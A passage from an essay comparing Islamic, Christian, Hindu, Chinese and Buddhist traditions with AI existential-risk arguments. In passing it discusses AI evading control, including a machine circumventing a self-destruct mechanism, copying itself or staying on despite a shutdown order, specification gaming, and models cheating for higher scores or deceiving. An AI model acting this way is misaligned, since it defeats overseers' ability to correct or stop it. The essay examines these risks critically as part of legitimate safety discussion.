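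Younas's Islamic examples are the Mahdi, a deliverer who comes near the end of time, and the Dajjal, a deceiver who roughly corresponds to the Christian Antichrist. Both have immense power, he writes, but they belong to a moral journey that God guides. He also cites the Confucian concern to keep power within harmonious relationships, and Indigenous American and African cosmologies in which people and spirits owe one another duties. His example from natural history is the dinosaurs. He concludes that people might recognise AI as an "other" and perhaps even honour it, and that its governance could be "less anxious, more relational", but says this does not mean dismissing legitimate risks.

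The evidence for this is thin. Younas quotes no scripture here and tells none of the stories. For the Islamic passage he cites a chapter called "Indigenous peoples" in a history of evil, and the two works he cites for the Confucian passage appear from their titles to be about Buddhism. The Mahdi is a human being, and many reports describe the Dajjal as one too, so neither is an obvious model for a non-human mind.

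The other half of the preprint is awkward for the argument as well. Younas looks at more than 100 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and research bodies around the world, and finds the same themes in them, including safety, fairness and accountability. He takes this as a sign that cultures are already creating an ethics together. But if stories about powerful beings strongly shaped how each culture approaches AI, the principles ought to differ more than they do. (Many of the documents cite one another, as he notes, which may explain much of the agreement.)

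### The jinn and Solomon

The jinn would have been a better example for Younas than either of the Islamic ones he chose. In the Qur'an, God makes jinn from smokeless fire and humans from clay, and creates both to worship him. Jinn think and choose as people do. In sura (chapter) 72, a group of them overhears a recitation of the Qur'an, believes it, and says that some jinn are righteous and others are not. Wicked jinn go to hell with wicked humans. Jinn are powerful non-human minds that live alongside people and answer to the same God, and Muslims do not expect them to wipe out humanity.

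Iblis, or Satan, is humanity's great enemy in the Quran. Sura 18 describes him as a jinni. He refuses God's order to bow to Adam because he was made from fire and thinks it is better than the clay Adam was made from. God lets him live until the end of time, and he spends that time leading people astray. In sura 14, Satan tells the damned that he never had any power over them except to call them, and that they chose to answer. Because he cannot force people, they are responsible for what he persuades them to do.

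In sura 34 of the Quran, King Solomon commands jinn by God's permission. They build him sanctuaries, statues, basins as large as reservoirs and cooking pots fixed to the ground, and God punishes with fire any who disobey. Solomon dies leaning on his staff, and the jinn go on working because they think he is still alive. They learn that he is dead when termites eat through the staff and his body falls. According to the classical commentary of Ibn Abbas and al-Firuzabadi, reproduced in *Verse. 3620*, he had been dead for a year.

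According to the commentary, people used to believe that jinn knew hidden things, and the fall of the body showed that the jinn did not. Anyone who thinks that people exaggerate what AI can do could use the story in the same way.

The verse adds that if the jinn had known, they would not have remained in their humiliating servitude. They were never loyal to Solomon and worked only while they believed that he could see them. In AI safety terms, he had control without alignment. The arrangement lasted for a year after his death because the jinn never checked on him, and it would be unwise to rely on a more intelligent workforce making the same mistake.

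Other people can't copy Solomon either. In sura 38 he asks God for a kingdom that nobody after him will have. In a report in al-Bukhari's collection, Muhammad overpowers a jinni that tries to interrupt his prayers. He wants to tie it to a pillar of the mosque so that everyone can see it in the morning, but he remembers Solomon's request and lets it go.

The genie who grants wishes comes from folk tales and has little to do with these jinn. Patheos' *Artificial Intelligence, the Golem, & the Genie* quotes Damien Williams, a professor of philosophy and data science, who says that genies grant desires "to the fullest extent of their logical implications". In this respect, genie stories resemble those of Midas and the monkey's paw. The jinn of the Qur'an have their own purposes and cause a different kind of trouble.

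### The Dajjal

Muslims know the Dajjal from the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did, which scholars gathered into the main Sunni collections in the ninth century. He does not appear in the Qur'an. *Antichrist-Dajjal II* (Lambden, 1982) quotes a hadith in which Muhammad says that between the creation of Adam and the last hour "there is no more serious matter than the Dajjāl".

Much of the danger lies in what he offers. He comes during a famine with a mountain of bread and a river of water. When people believe in him, he orders the sky to rain and the earth to grow crops, and their animals come home with full udders. Those who refuse him wake up with nothing. He also brings a paradise and a hell, but each is really the other. He cuts a young man in two and calls him back to life, and he claims to be God.

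According to *Sahih Muslim, Hadith 2937*, Muhammad spoke of the Dajjal one morning in a way that made his companions imagine the Dajjal was in the palm trees nearby, and that evening he could still see the fear in their faces. He told them that he feared many other things for them besides the Dajjal. In Ibn Majah's collection he names one of these, the hidden idolatry of a man who prays more beautifully because somebody is watching. In this tradition the Dajjal is the gravest matter in history, yet people are also warned not to let him distract them from nearer dangers. Khlaaf and LeCun make a similar point about fears of extinction.

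In the hadith, the Dajjal is beyond human control, contrary to Younas's claim that Muslims do not see such figures as uncontrollable threats. Muhammad once suspected that a boy in Medina might be the Dajjal, and his companion Umar offered to kill the boy, but Muhammad refused. In Lambden's version, he says that if the boy is the Dajjal, Umar is not the one to deal with him, because only Jesus can. In al-Bukhari's version, he adds that if the boy is somebody else, killing him will do no good. Muhammad thus rejects killing the boy as a precaution, because it would not work if he were the Dajjal and would be a crime if he were not.

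Younas is right, though, that God keeps the danger within limits, and the hadith describe these limits in detail. The word "unbeliever" is written between the Dajjal's eyes, where every Muslim can read it, educated or not. Angels guard the gates of Medina against him, and he cannot enter Mecca either. He has forty days. The first is as long as a year, the second as long as a month, the third as long as a week, and the rest are ordinary, which makes about fourteen months. Then Jesus comes down at a white minaret in Damascus, catches him at the gate of Ludd (the town of Lod, in present-day Israel) and kills him. In Shi'i tradition, the Mahdi usually kills him.

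In *Sunan Abi Dawud 4321*, Muhammad promises to dispute with the Dajjal on people's behalf if the Dajjal comes in his lifetime. Otherwise, each man must dispute for himself, and God will look after every Muslim. Muhammad tells people to recite the opening verses of sura 18 as protection.

In the long hadith in Muslim's collection, the hordes of Gog and Magog overrun the earth after the Dajjal's death, and God destroys them. Food then becomes so plentiful that one pomegranate feeds a whole group. Later, a gentle wind takes the souls of the believers, and the last hour comes upon the wicked people who remain. Humanity's life on earth ends soon after the Dajjal, but God ends it, and a judgement follows.

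The Dajjal is also a poor example of a non-Western alternative. Lambden thinks that Muslims took many of his features, including the blind eye, from Jewish and Christian stories about the Antichrist, and that his name may come from the Syriac word for "liar". The borrowing happened early, since Carlson's *Dajjal and Jesus, apocalyptic opposition* traces the Dajjal's fight with Jesus to a book Nu'aym ibn Hammad wrote before 843.

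### The beast and its speaking image

Christians have a related story in the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, which most scholars date to the late first century. In chapter 13, a dragon gives its power to a beast that rises from the sea. A second beast comes out of the earth, calls down fire from heaven and persuades people to make an image of the first. The second beast then gives the image breath, so that it speaks and has anyone who refuses to worship it killed. Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark on the right hand or forehead.

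The image of the beast in Revelation looks more like a machine than any other being in these scriptures, and some preachers now identify it with AI. People make the image, but the power that animates it comes from elsewhere, so it belongs partly with human-made beings like the golem and partly with beings like the Dajjal that people did not make. Historians more often connect it with the worship of Roman emperors, whose statues stood in the cities where John's first readers lived.

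Like the hadith, Revelation sets tight limits on the power of the beings it describes. John says repeatedly that the beasts were "given" their powers, and the first has authority for only forty-two months. In chapter 19 both beasts are thrown into a lake of fire, and in chapter 21 a new heaven and a new earth replace the old ones.

### Two Hindu boons

In many Hindu stories, an asura (a demon and rival of the gods) performs severe austerities, and a god carelessly rewards him with the boon he asks for, which makes him dangerously powerful. Two of the best-known cases appear in the *Bhagavata Purana* (trans. Tagare, 1950), a Sanskrit work in praise of Vishnu, probably from the ninth or tenth century.

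Hiranyakashipu, king of the demons, stands on his toes with his arms in the air for a hundred years of the gods, or 36,000 human years, while ants eat his flesh. The heat from his head scorches the universe, and the gods beg Brahma, the creator, to do something. They also tell him that Hiranyakashipu wants to take Brahma's position or, failing that, to reverse the moral order so that sin leads to happiness. The austerities impress Brahma so much that he offers Hiranyakashipu whatever he likes.

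Hiranyakashipu asks for protection from one kind of death after another, and for sole rule over all embodied beings. He then terrorises the universe until Vishnu bursts out of a pillar of his palace as Narasimha, half man and half lion. Vedabase's *Lord Nṛsiṁhadeva Slays the King of the Demons*, an edition from the Hare Krishna movement, describes the killing, which respects every condition:

| What Hiranyakashipu asked for | How Narasimha kills him |
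| --- | --- |
| No being that Brahma created may kill him | Brahma did not create Vishnu |
| Not indoors or outdoors | In the doorway of the assembly hall |
| Not by day or by night | At dusk |
| Not with a weapon | With fingernails |
| Not on the earth or in the sky | On Narasimha's lap |
| Not by a man or a beast | Narasimha is half of each |
| Not by a god, a demon or a great serpent | Vishnu, for his worshippers, ranks above all the gods |
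| Not by anything living or dead | Fingernails again, which are arguably neither |

Some of these answers come from interpreters. The verses about the killing do not mention the time of day. The detail of dusk comes from the edition's summary and commentary, and from retellings such as UCLA's. The argument about the nails also comes from the commentary in Vedabase. The answer about gods will satisfy only someone who already believes that Vishnu is more than one god among many.

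According to another Vedabase commentary, Brahma could not grant immortality because he is not immortal himself, so Hiranyakashipu tried to get it indirectly. He asks for protection under pairs of opposite conditions that seem to cover every case. Each pair leaves out an in-between case, however, and an opponent can kill him by meeting all the in-between conditions at once. In the *Ramayana*, the demon king Ravana makes a cruder mistake by asking for protection from gods and demons but not from humans, whom he thinks beneath his notice. Vishnu is born as the human prince Rama and kills him.

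AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for when a system satisfies the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose. In the Narasimha story, the god does this to the demon Hiranyakashipu, who wrote the specification. A company that tried to restrain a superintelligence with a list of forbidden actions would be in Hiranyakashipu's position, because the system would need to find only one borderline case that the company had failed to anticipate.

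Brahma makes a different mistake. He grants enormous power, with no conditions on its use and no way to take it back, to someone whose intentions he has just heard. The beings who come to thank Narasimha say that Hiranyakashipu took the gods' share of the sacrifices and families' offerings to their dead, and forced whole classes of celestial beings to work for him without pay. If such a regime could never end, it would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. In Vedabase's *ŚB 7.10.30*, Vishnu blames Brahma and tells him that granting boons to demons is as dangerous as feeding milk to a snake, and that he must not do it again.

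The other demon is Vrika, better known as Bhasmasura, the "ash demon". In Tagare's translation, he asks a sage which of the great gods is quickest to please, and the sage recommends Shiva. Vrika cuts flesh from his body and burns it as an offering, and on the seventh day he starts to cut off his own head. Shiva stops him, heals him and offers him a boon. Vrika asks that anyone whose head he touches with his palm should die. Shiva is dismayed for a moment, then laughs and agrees.

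Vrika wants Shiva's wife, and he decides to test the boon on Shiva first. The god flees across the earth and heaven with the demon behind him, and none of the other gods knows how to help. At last Vishnu, in the form of a polite young student, asks Vrika why he is so tired. He hears the story and says that nobody takes Shiva's word seriously these days. Vrika could easily check by putting his hand on his own head. Vrika does so and dies. (In a popular version, Vishnu becomes a beautiful dancer, and the demon copies her movements until his hand touches his head.)

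Shiva forgot to exempt himself from the power he gave Vrika, and the demon immediately wanted to try it on him. Shiva was saved by a trick rather than by rewording the boon, and the trick worked because Vrika was stupid enough to fall for it, like the golem of Chelm when the rabbi told it to take off his boots. Both boon stories also come from a book written to praise Vishnu, so Vishnu is the one who solves the problems other gods cause. Worshippers of Shiva tell a sequel to the first story, in which Narasimha's rage threatens the world and Shiva has to become a still stronger beast, Sharabha, to subdue him.

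### Who guarantees the ending

The five questions bring out what these stories share:

| Being | Where does it come from? | What does it want? | Who answers for it? | What stops it? | Does the world survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solomon's jinn | God, from fire | To be free of their labour | Each jinni, before God | God's punishment, and the belief that Solomon is watching | Yes |
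| The Dajjal | Human parents, in some reports | Worship | He does, and each person answers for following him | Jesus or the Mahdi | For a while, until God ends it |
| The beast and its image | The sea; people make the image | Worship | The beasts and those who worship them | Christ | A new world replaces it |
| Hiranyakashipu | Birth as a demon, after a curse | To rule everything | Brahma, according to Vishnu | Vishnu | Yes |
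| Vrika | Birth as a demon | Shiva's wife | Vrika, according to Vishnu, though Shiva gave the boon | A trick by Vishnu | Yes |

Most of these beings do not "withdraw or disappear", as Younas puts it. Jesus runs the Dajjal through with a spear in one report, Narasimha tears Hiranyakashipu open, and the beasts burn. But in every case a power greater than the dangerous being exists, and believers know that it will win. History also has a purpose that includes the danger. Vishnu's attendants even call Hiranyakashipu's death a mercy, because he had been Vishnu's servant Jaya until a curse turned him into a demon.

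The existential-risk view offers no such assurance. This difference is between religious stories and secular arguments rather than between the West and other cultures. Revelation offers Christians the same assurance that the hadith offer Muslims, while atheist engineers in Beijing and California both lack it.

Younas's conclusion is therefore strongest for believers. A Muslim who accepts these hadith has a reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone in the next decade, because the Mahdi, the Dajjal and Jesus have yet to come, and people must still be alive when they do. The inference is valid and doesn't depend on any fact about machine learning. But it applies only to the survival of humanity as a whole. The Mongol sack of Baghdad in 1258, in which the caliph was killed, didn't contradict the hadith, and neither would an AI disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people.

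The same tradition warns believers against complacency. In al-Tirmidhi's collection, a man asks whether he should tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. In Abu Dawud's collection, Muhammad advises anyone who hears of the Dajjal to keep away from him, because a man confident in his faith will go to the Dajjal and end up following him. A Muslim could reasonably apply both pieces of advice to AI.

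An ending that reassures one community can also threaten its neighbours, even though Younas presents such traditions as resources for coexistence. The thirteenth-century commentator al-Baydawi, whom Lambden quotes, writes that after killing the Dajjal, Jesus will demolish the churches and synagogues and kill the Christians who do not believe in him correctly. Many traditions promise a rescue, but this gives nobody more security than their own tradition does, because someone who relies on the return of Jesus cannot also rely on Vishnu.

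Non-believers think the reassuring part of each story, in which a god steps in, is untrue. Without God, the Dajjal is a very persuasive being who controls the food supply and whom no human can stop. Without Vishnu, Shiva is still running from the demon. These versions are at least as frightening as the paperclip factory, so a non-believer who wants to be less anxious about AI needs another reason.

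Part of Younas's argument still holds. People can treat the arrival of a powerful being as a moral test whether or not anyone is judging them, and Vishnu's rebuke to Brahma makes sense to a reader who believes in neither. The limits on the Dajjal are also much like those people would want on a dangerous machine: a sign that anyone can read, places it cannot enter, a fixed term and someone who can end it. God provides all four in the hadith, but on the existential-risk view people have to put them in place before the machine arrives.

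## Arguments from Chinese and Buddhist philosophy

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, thinks Chinese philosophy offers a reason to be calm about AI that doesn't depend on a god intervening. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she writes that there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West about existential risks from AI. She traces the difference to ideas that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism share.

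Her claim is only about existential risk. She says that Chinese philosophers worry as much as Western ones about the loss of autonomy and purpose, and that Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that look after the elderly threaten the family duties their ethics rests on. Her article draws on 18 months of meetings between AI scientists and philosophers, which her centre began in late 2017, and cites no survey. The meetings led to the book *Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song, 2021), which has essays by nine philosophers.

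### Song's three grounds

Song begins with non-anthropocentrism, the view that humans are not supreme among beings. In classical Chinese thought, heaven, earth and humanity form a trinity, and people flourish only if they follow the laws of nature. The eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai called heaven his father, earth his mother, other people his brothers and everything else his companions. Daoists trace everything, including people, to one source, the *dao* or Way. Buddhists count humans as one kind of sentient being among many. In *Context and Inquiry*, which opens her introduction to the book, Song argues that if humans are only one form of existence, living with more capable machines need not end in dystopia.

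This view could reduce fear by making people think a catastrophe is less likely or by making them mind one less, and Song does not separate the two. Only the likelihood bears on whether the danger is real, and it does not depend on humanity's rank among beings. The paperclip factory would take people apart regardless of how important they thought they were. It is also unclear whether the traditions give people reason to mind less. A machine that turned the solar system into paperclips would destroy the animals, rivers and mountains too, so a person who values all of these has more to lose.

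Song also argues from the same idea that, because AI is not natural, respect for natural ways of life should guide it and sometimes suppress it. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, quotes Chinese government documents that call for "people-centered" AI and make humans ultimately responsible for it. But she finds a difference in tone from European Union guidelines, which claim a unique moral primacy for human beings, while a 2022 Chinese foreign ministry paper does not mention primacy.

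Song also appeals to the acceptance of change. The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, is an ancient divination manual that Confucians and Daoists both treat as a classic. Song thinks its core teaching is that everything constantly changes, so uncertainty is normal and doesn't need correcting. She quotes its German translator Richard Wilhelm: "There is no situation without a way out." According to *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions* (2024), Robin Wang, a scholar of Daoism, thinks the same emphasis on change can support the development of AI.

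This is a sensible attitude to most new technology, including AI that destroys people's jobs, because someone who loses one trade can often learn another. But by definition, humanity can't recover from an existential catastrophe, which might leave no one alive to adapt.

The *Book of Changes* can also support the opposite conclusion. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and another contributor to Song's book, takes from it the idea of *shengsheng*, the continued flourishing of life. The classic credits early people with inventing fishing nets, ploughs, boats and houses, and Zhao thinks they made these to secure a future for themselves. He concludes that nobody should develop a technology capable of destroying humanity.

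Song's last argument is based on self-cultivation. All three traditions ask people to examine and improve themselves, so many Chinese philosophers see human character as the problem to fix. Song argues that people cannot create morally sound AI unless they are ethically responsible themselves. She wants harmony and compassion to replace zero-sum competition, and adds that better people would give AI better data to learn from. The Buddhist contributor Liu Fenghe compares any remedy that leaves human ignorance and egoism in place to drawing water with a bamboo basket.

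The point about data is a good one, since language models learn from what people write. Good character is not enough, however. The rabbi's wife meant no harm, but she flooded her kitchen by leaving something out of an order. Song reports that all the contributors expect curiosity and the pursuit of profit to keep people developing such technologies. If human character is the problem and people will build the machines before it improves, that is a reason to worry more, not less.

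### What the nine philosophers think

Song mentions a simpler explanation almost in passing. Many Chinese philosophers, she says, are "simply not convinced" that machine intelligence will exceed ours. A person who believes this has no reason to panic, whether in Beijing or Berlin, and the explanation needs no cosmology. (Liu's doubts do come from his metaphysics. He holds that only Being, the ground of everything that exists, can produce consciousness, so a machine can never have a consciousness of its own.)

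This kind of doubt depends on what machines can do, and the philosophers met more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Liu's version also doesn't address the standard argument, which doesn't require the machine to be conscious.

The contributors disagree widely, as Song's introduction makes clear:

| Contributor | Approach | View of very capable or conscious AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gan Chunsong | Confucian | Horror that such machines might set their own goals and use their superiority to protect them |
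| Li Chenyang | Confucian | A "companion" within the moral order, with higher standing if it can make ethical decisions |
| Stephen Angle | Confucian | A possible guide for people who want to improve their conduct |
| Roger Ames | Confucian cosmology | The latest in a long line of human inventions |
| Robin Wang | Daoist philosophy | Far off, and acceptable only if it brings people closer to the Way |
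| Gai Fei | Daoist religion | Welcome, perhaps as a new class of immortal, the "Digital Celestials" |
| Liu Fenghe | Buddhist | Conscious machines are impossible |
| Zhang Xianglong | Phenomenology and Eastern theories of mind | Present methods contain "the seeds of consciousness", and human kindness should tame them |
| Zhao Tingyang | Confucian and political philosophy | People should stop before machines can reflect on themselves |

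A contributor's tradition predicts these opinions poorly. Gan and Li are both Confucians, yet Gan is horrified by a prospect in which Li sees a possible companion. Gan and Zhao know the same classics as their colleagues but are not calm, which suggests that non-anthropocentrism does not produce calm by itself. Song may still be right that the traditions make calm easier to defend, but that is a weaker claim than that they cause it.

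### The gardener and the well-sweep

Chinese philosophers also argued about machines long before AI. *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, excerpted in Big Think (2025), points out that early practitioners of the schools Song relies on often criticized machines. The best-known criticism is in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic whose oldest parts date from about the fourth century BC.

Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old gardener who climbs down into a well, fills a jar, carries it up and pours it over his vegetables. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a pivoting beam with a weight at one end, which can water a hundred plots in a day with little effort. The gardener replies that he knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who have machines end up with machine business, and machine business gives them a machine heart, which leaves the spirit no rest. Zigong reports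 this to Confucius, who answers that the man looks after what is inside him and neglects what is outside, so even this story doesn't simply side with the gardener.

The gardener expects the well-sweep to work, and he worries about what it will do to the person who uses it, not about losing control of it. His objection would apply equally to a perfectly obedient AI, so it supports the concern about autonomy and purpose and has little to do with extinction. But according to Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, stories of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds in the same period, the Warring States (475–221 BC), led people to worry about destruction beyond human control.

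Other ancient Chinese thinkers, such as the Mohists, liked technology. These followers of the philosopher Mozi defended the artisan's work of making new things against the Confucian ideal of handing down old ones. Ancient Chinese thought is varied enough that a modern writer can find a precedent for almost any attitude to AI. According to Big Think's excerpt, claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can also easily serve business interests and national ambitions. That is a reason to check such claims carefully, but it does not mean Song's are wrong.

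### Zhao Tingyang's conditions for safety

Jeffrey Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced English readers to a long essay in which Zhao treats superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao also has four nearer-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, AI weapons, and people's alienation from one another. He expects new jobs to replace most of the lost ones. Alienation troubles him more because if machines meet every need, people will no longer need each other and may lose interest in each other.

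Zhao thinks a machine becomes a mortal danger when it becomes aware of itself. He believes people can control any machine that can't reflect on its own rules, however powerful, and he regards a program that beats every human at Go as just an interesting robot. Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, that Zhao fears a self-conscious machine could rewrite its own programs and society's norms to suit itself. Humanity would then face what Zhao calls "de-existence".

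Zhao is less worried than Bostrom about machines that lack self-awareness. Bostrom's paperclip-maker doesn't need self-awareness to be dangerous, so if Bostrom is right, a ban on self-aware machines would miss some of the dangerous ones.

One of the conditions Zhao proposes for safety is almost unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines don't have to compete for it. This would work for a machine whose goal required a fixed amount of energy, but one with an unlimited goal would use any amount available, so abundance would only postpone the competition.

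Another condition is a self-destruct mechanism, which Zhao names after the logician Kurt Gödel. It destroys the AI if the AI tries to alter or delete its program or the mechanism itself. But a machine can do terrible harm without altering anything. The golem at the well, for example, followed its original orders throughout, so it would never have triggered the mechanism.

Zhao himself also notes that a self-aware machine might find a way around the mechanism, or might malfunction and destroy itself after people had come to depend on it for survival. He concludes that the only completely safe course is to prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

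Zhao also rejects the idea of giving AI human values. He argues that people fight over values and emotions, and that a free machine would delete an ethical code that served only humans, much as people delete a virus. If superintelligence does come, he hopes it will have no desires, and he compares such a mind to the Buddha nature. He advises against creating anything like the Monkey King from the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West*, who rampages through heaven until the Buddha traps him under a mountain. The gods still consider him dangerous there, and he stops being a threat only when he becomes a Buddha himself. In the novel he spends the years in between wearing a golden band that tightens painfully when his master recites a spell, and the band vanishes once he no longer needs it. In AI safety terms, the story includes both control and alignment, but the Buddha supplies both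 the band and the power to trap him.

Zhao's political remedy is *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old Chinese term for the whole world under one order. He imagines a system with no outsiders, in which a global authority could limit dangerous technologies. The system would put reducing mutual harm ahead of maximising anyone's gain, and would count a change as an improvement only if everybody benefited. Critics such as the political scientist William Callahan suspect that the idea would justify Chinese dominance. An authority able to close any laboratory on Earth would also be very hard to remove if it became as tyrannical as Hiranyakashipu, whoever ran it. Bostrom has also discussed strong global governance as a protection, which raises the same difficulty.

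### Yang Qingfeng, Zeng Yi and the scientists

Another philosopher, Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University in Shanghai, reviews ways of preventing catastrophe in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025). He finds that alignment becomes paradoxical when the weak have to control the strong. Other proposals would weaken a superintelligence, for instance by feeding models so much machine-made data that their performance collapses. According to Yang, the person who proposed the "Gödel bomb" has since abandoned it.

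Yang proposes that a superintelligence should treat "humans as ends" as its supreme principle. If people order it to shut down, it should do so without trying to dissuade them or copying itself elsewhere. The principle resembles Immanuel Kant's ethics more than any Chinese philosopher's. It describes the behaviour people want, but engineers would still have to find a way to produce it. A machine that ran a hospital might also conclude that treating its patients as ends required it to stay on despite such an order.

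Yang and his team followed this with a book. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) summarises the book's view that the greatest threat from superintelligence is its "autonomous logic", more than any malevolence. Even an aligned system could bring about a "civilizational reset" by carrying out human goals without limit, which is close to the paperclip argument. Yang proposes a mutually beneficial contract between humans and superintelligence as a remedy. Contracts normally hold because each side gains from keeping them or a court can enforce them, and it isn't obvious that either would be true of a partner that could take what it wanted. Zhao, who recommends the book, adds that every strategy has shortcomings and may fail. The announcement also describes the book as one of few Chinese monographs to treat superintelligence systematically,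 which gives Song some support.

The views of Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, fit less easily into a contrast between Chinese harmony and Western alarm. He wrote an essay on a harmonious society of humans and AI for the Chinese edition of Song's book, according to the Berggruen Institute. In a February 2026 interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he warns that a superintelligence could amplify even a small deviation from human values into a catastrophe. He expects training on human feedback to fail for superintelligence, and hopes that AI can develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. He would rather slow development until safety has a solid foundation.

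Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume that nobody in China discusses these risks. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models. He had already written about a machine "superbrain" in 2015, mostly with hope, though he admitted that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. Logogram warns that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party in public, so readers can't take every statement at face value. But most of the statements it cites are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, so the speakers were probably not performing for foreigners.

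### Buddhist proposals and a test

Some researchers have tried to use Buddhist ideas to design safe AI. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor et al., 2022) proposes that intelligence grows with the range of what a being cares about. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it, while a person can work for strangers or children not yet born. The widest range belongs to the bodhisattva, who in Mahayana Buddhism vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. If greater intelligence required wider care, a superintelligence would be kinder than humans.

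The trouble is that "care" can mean either having goals that involve something or wishing it well. The paperclip-maker has goals for every atom in the solar system, but it wishes nobody well. A wider range of goals may well go with greater intelligence, but goodwill must have another source.

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, try to build the goodwill in. They work mostly at universities in Australia, Europe and the United States, and they describe AI alignment as perhaps "the greatest existential challenge of our time". For them Buddhism is a source of remedies, and they don't use it to play down the danger. They want AI to have four qualities:

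- Mindfulness: it continuously monitors its own reasoning for biases and new subgoals.
- Emptiness: it treats every belief and goal as provisional.
- Non-duality: it draws no rigid line between itself and others.
- Boundless care: it works to relieve the suffering of all beings.

Developers could write these qualities into a charter that a model uses to criticise its own answers, or reward a model when its reasoning shows them. A more ambitious plan uses active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses. If the agent expects others to be well, their suffering creates a mismatch, which the agent acts to reduce.

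Emptiness is appealing because a machine that held its paperclip-making goal lightly would have less reason to fight for it. Like Russell's machine that remains uncertain about what people want, it could change course. But the instruction that Laukkonen and colleagues wrote for emptiness also tells the model to treat its rules as guidelines "rather than fixed imperatives", and that could weaken a rule against helping a poisoner as easily as it weakens a harmful goal. Care, like Midas's wish, could be carried out too literally. A machine that set out only to minimise suffering could succeed by leaving nobody alive to suffer. Buddhist compassion does not mean this, but the designers would have to make the machine follow the intended meaning.

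In a pilot test, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests. Each prompt went in once unchanged and once with each of six sets of instructions. GPT-4o then also graded the answers:

| Instructions | Mean score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation (the model first reflects on its assumptions, then answers) | 68.9 |
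| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

Every gain was statistically significant except the one for emptiness alone (p = 0.19). The combined instructions raised the score by about 15 points, or roughly 0.96 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance make up 40% of the score, so it doesn't measure only safety. The combined instructions end by asking the model to be honest about uncertainty, careful about harm and compassionate, and the grader gives marks for all three. In one of the published examples, a student asks for help cheating in a test. The unprompted model refuses in a single sentence, while the model with instructions for boundless care refuses kindly and suggests ways to study. The second answer is more helpful, but neither helps the student cheat. Another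 example does show a difference in safety. When a user asks for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character, the unprompted model gives some advice, while the contemplative one suggests respectful dialogue.

The comparison also lacks a control with no Buddhist content. An equally long instruction to think about possible harms and be kind might have done just as well, so the test can't show that the Buddhist ideas made the difference. AILuminate measures how a model answers bad requests from users, not whether it would seek power or resist being switched off, which the principles are supposed to prevent. Laukkonen and colleagues call the work a first demonstration and accept that benchmarks mostly measure outward behaviour. They also warn that a model might comply with a charter on the surface but miss its intent.

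More direct evidence may come from a different method, used in a 2024 experiment that Laukkonen and colleagues cite. Carauleanu and colleagues trained models to process information about themselves and about others in more similar ways, and found that the models deceived less. The training at least changes the model internally, and it gives non-duality a meaning that engineers can test.

### Living with stronger beings

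Song's most general argument for calm is that "human beings have always lived with other forms of existence", some of them more capable than us in certain ways. The publisher's description of her book concludes that living with more capable programs "will not inevitably lead to a dystopia". Even Christiano could agree that dystopia is not inevitable, but the argument shows that people will probably be safe only if AI resembles the forms of existence they have already lived with.

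The non-human neighbours that everyone agrees exist, such as tigers, floods and epidemics, are poor models for AI because, although they are stronger than people in some respects, none of them can plan better than a person. Daoist immortals can, but they differ from AI in what they want. The *Zhuangzi* describes a holy being on a distant mountain who eats no grain and lives on wind and dew, and so competes with nobody for food. Many immortals also began as humans and gained their powers through long self-discipline, so their restraint grew with their power. AI systems need electricity and large buildings, and developers can make them more capable without making them more restrained. The inference from immortals to AI assumes that the newcomer will want little or will hold itself back, which is what the two sides dispute. Zhao's condition of unlimited energy is in effect an attempt to remove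 competition for energy, as the immortals' diet removes competition for food.

Survival so far is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only peoples who survived stronger beings can say that they have always lived with them. Dodos had also survived until sailors landed on Mauritius, and then they died out.

Song's side can fairly reply that the existential-risk view also makes an unproven assumption about the newcomer's goals, that they will conflict with ours unless somebody prevents it. A Confucian could add that people acquire their goals as sons, daughters, neighbours and colleagues, and that AI systems likewise learn from human writing and approval. Song therefore likes a test proposed by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in which a machine has to work as a home carer and help a person live independently and with dignity. This would reveal far more about a machine than a conversation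 does. But a machine could also behave well in the home because good behaviour earned high scores, and Christiano worries about what such a machine would do when cheating earned higher ones.

Song's best answer is that fear can make the development of AI less safe. The United States and China lead that development, and if each expects the other to use AI as a weapon, each has a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Under harmony as Song describes it, both would respect their differences and work together, which would be good advice even if superintelligence were as dangerous as Zhao believes. Zeng also recommends cooperation, but he starts from the danger. He wants an international institution to coordinate AI safety because haste could put human society in an irreversible position.

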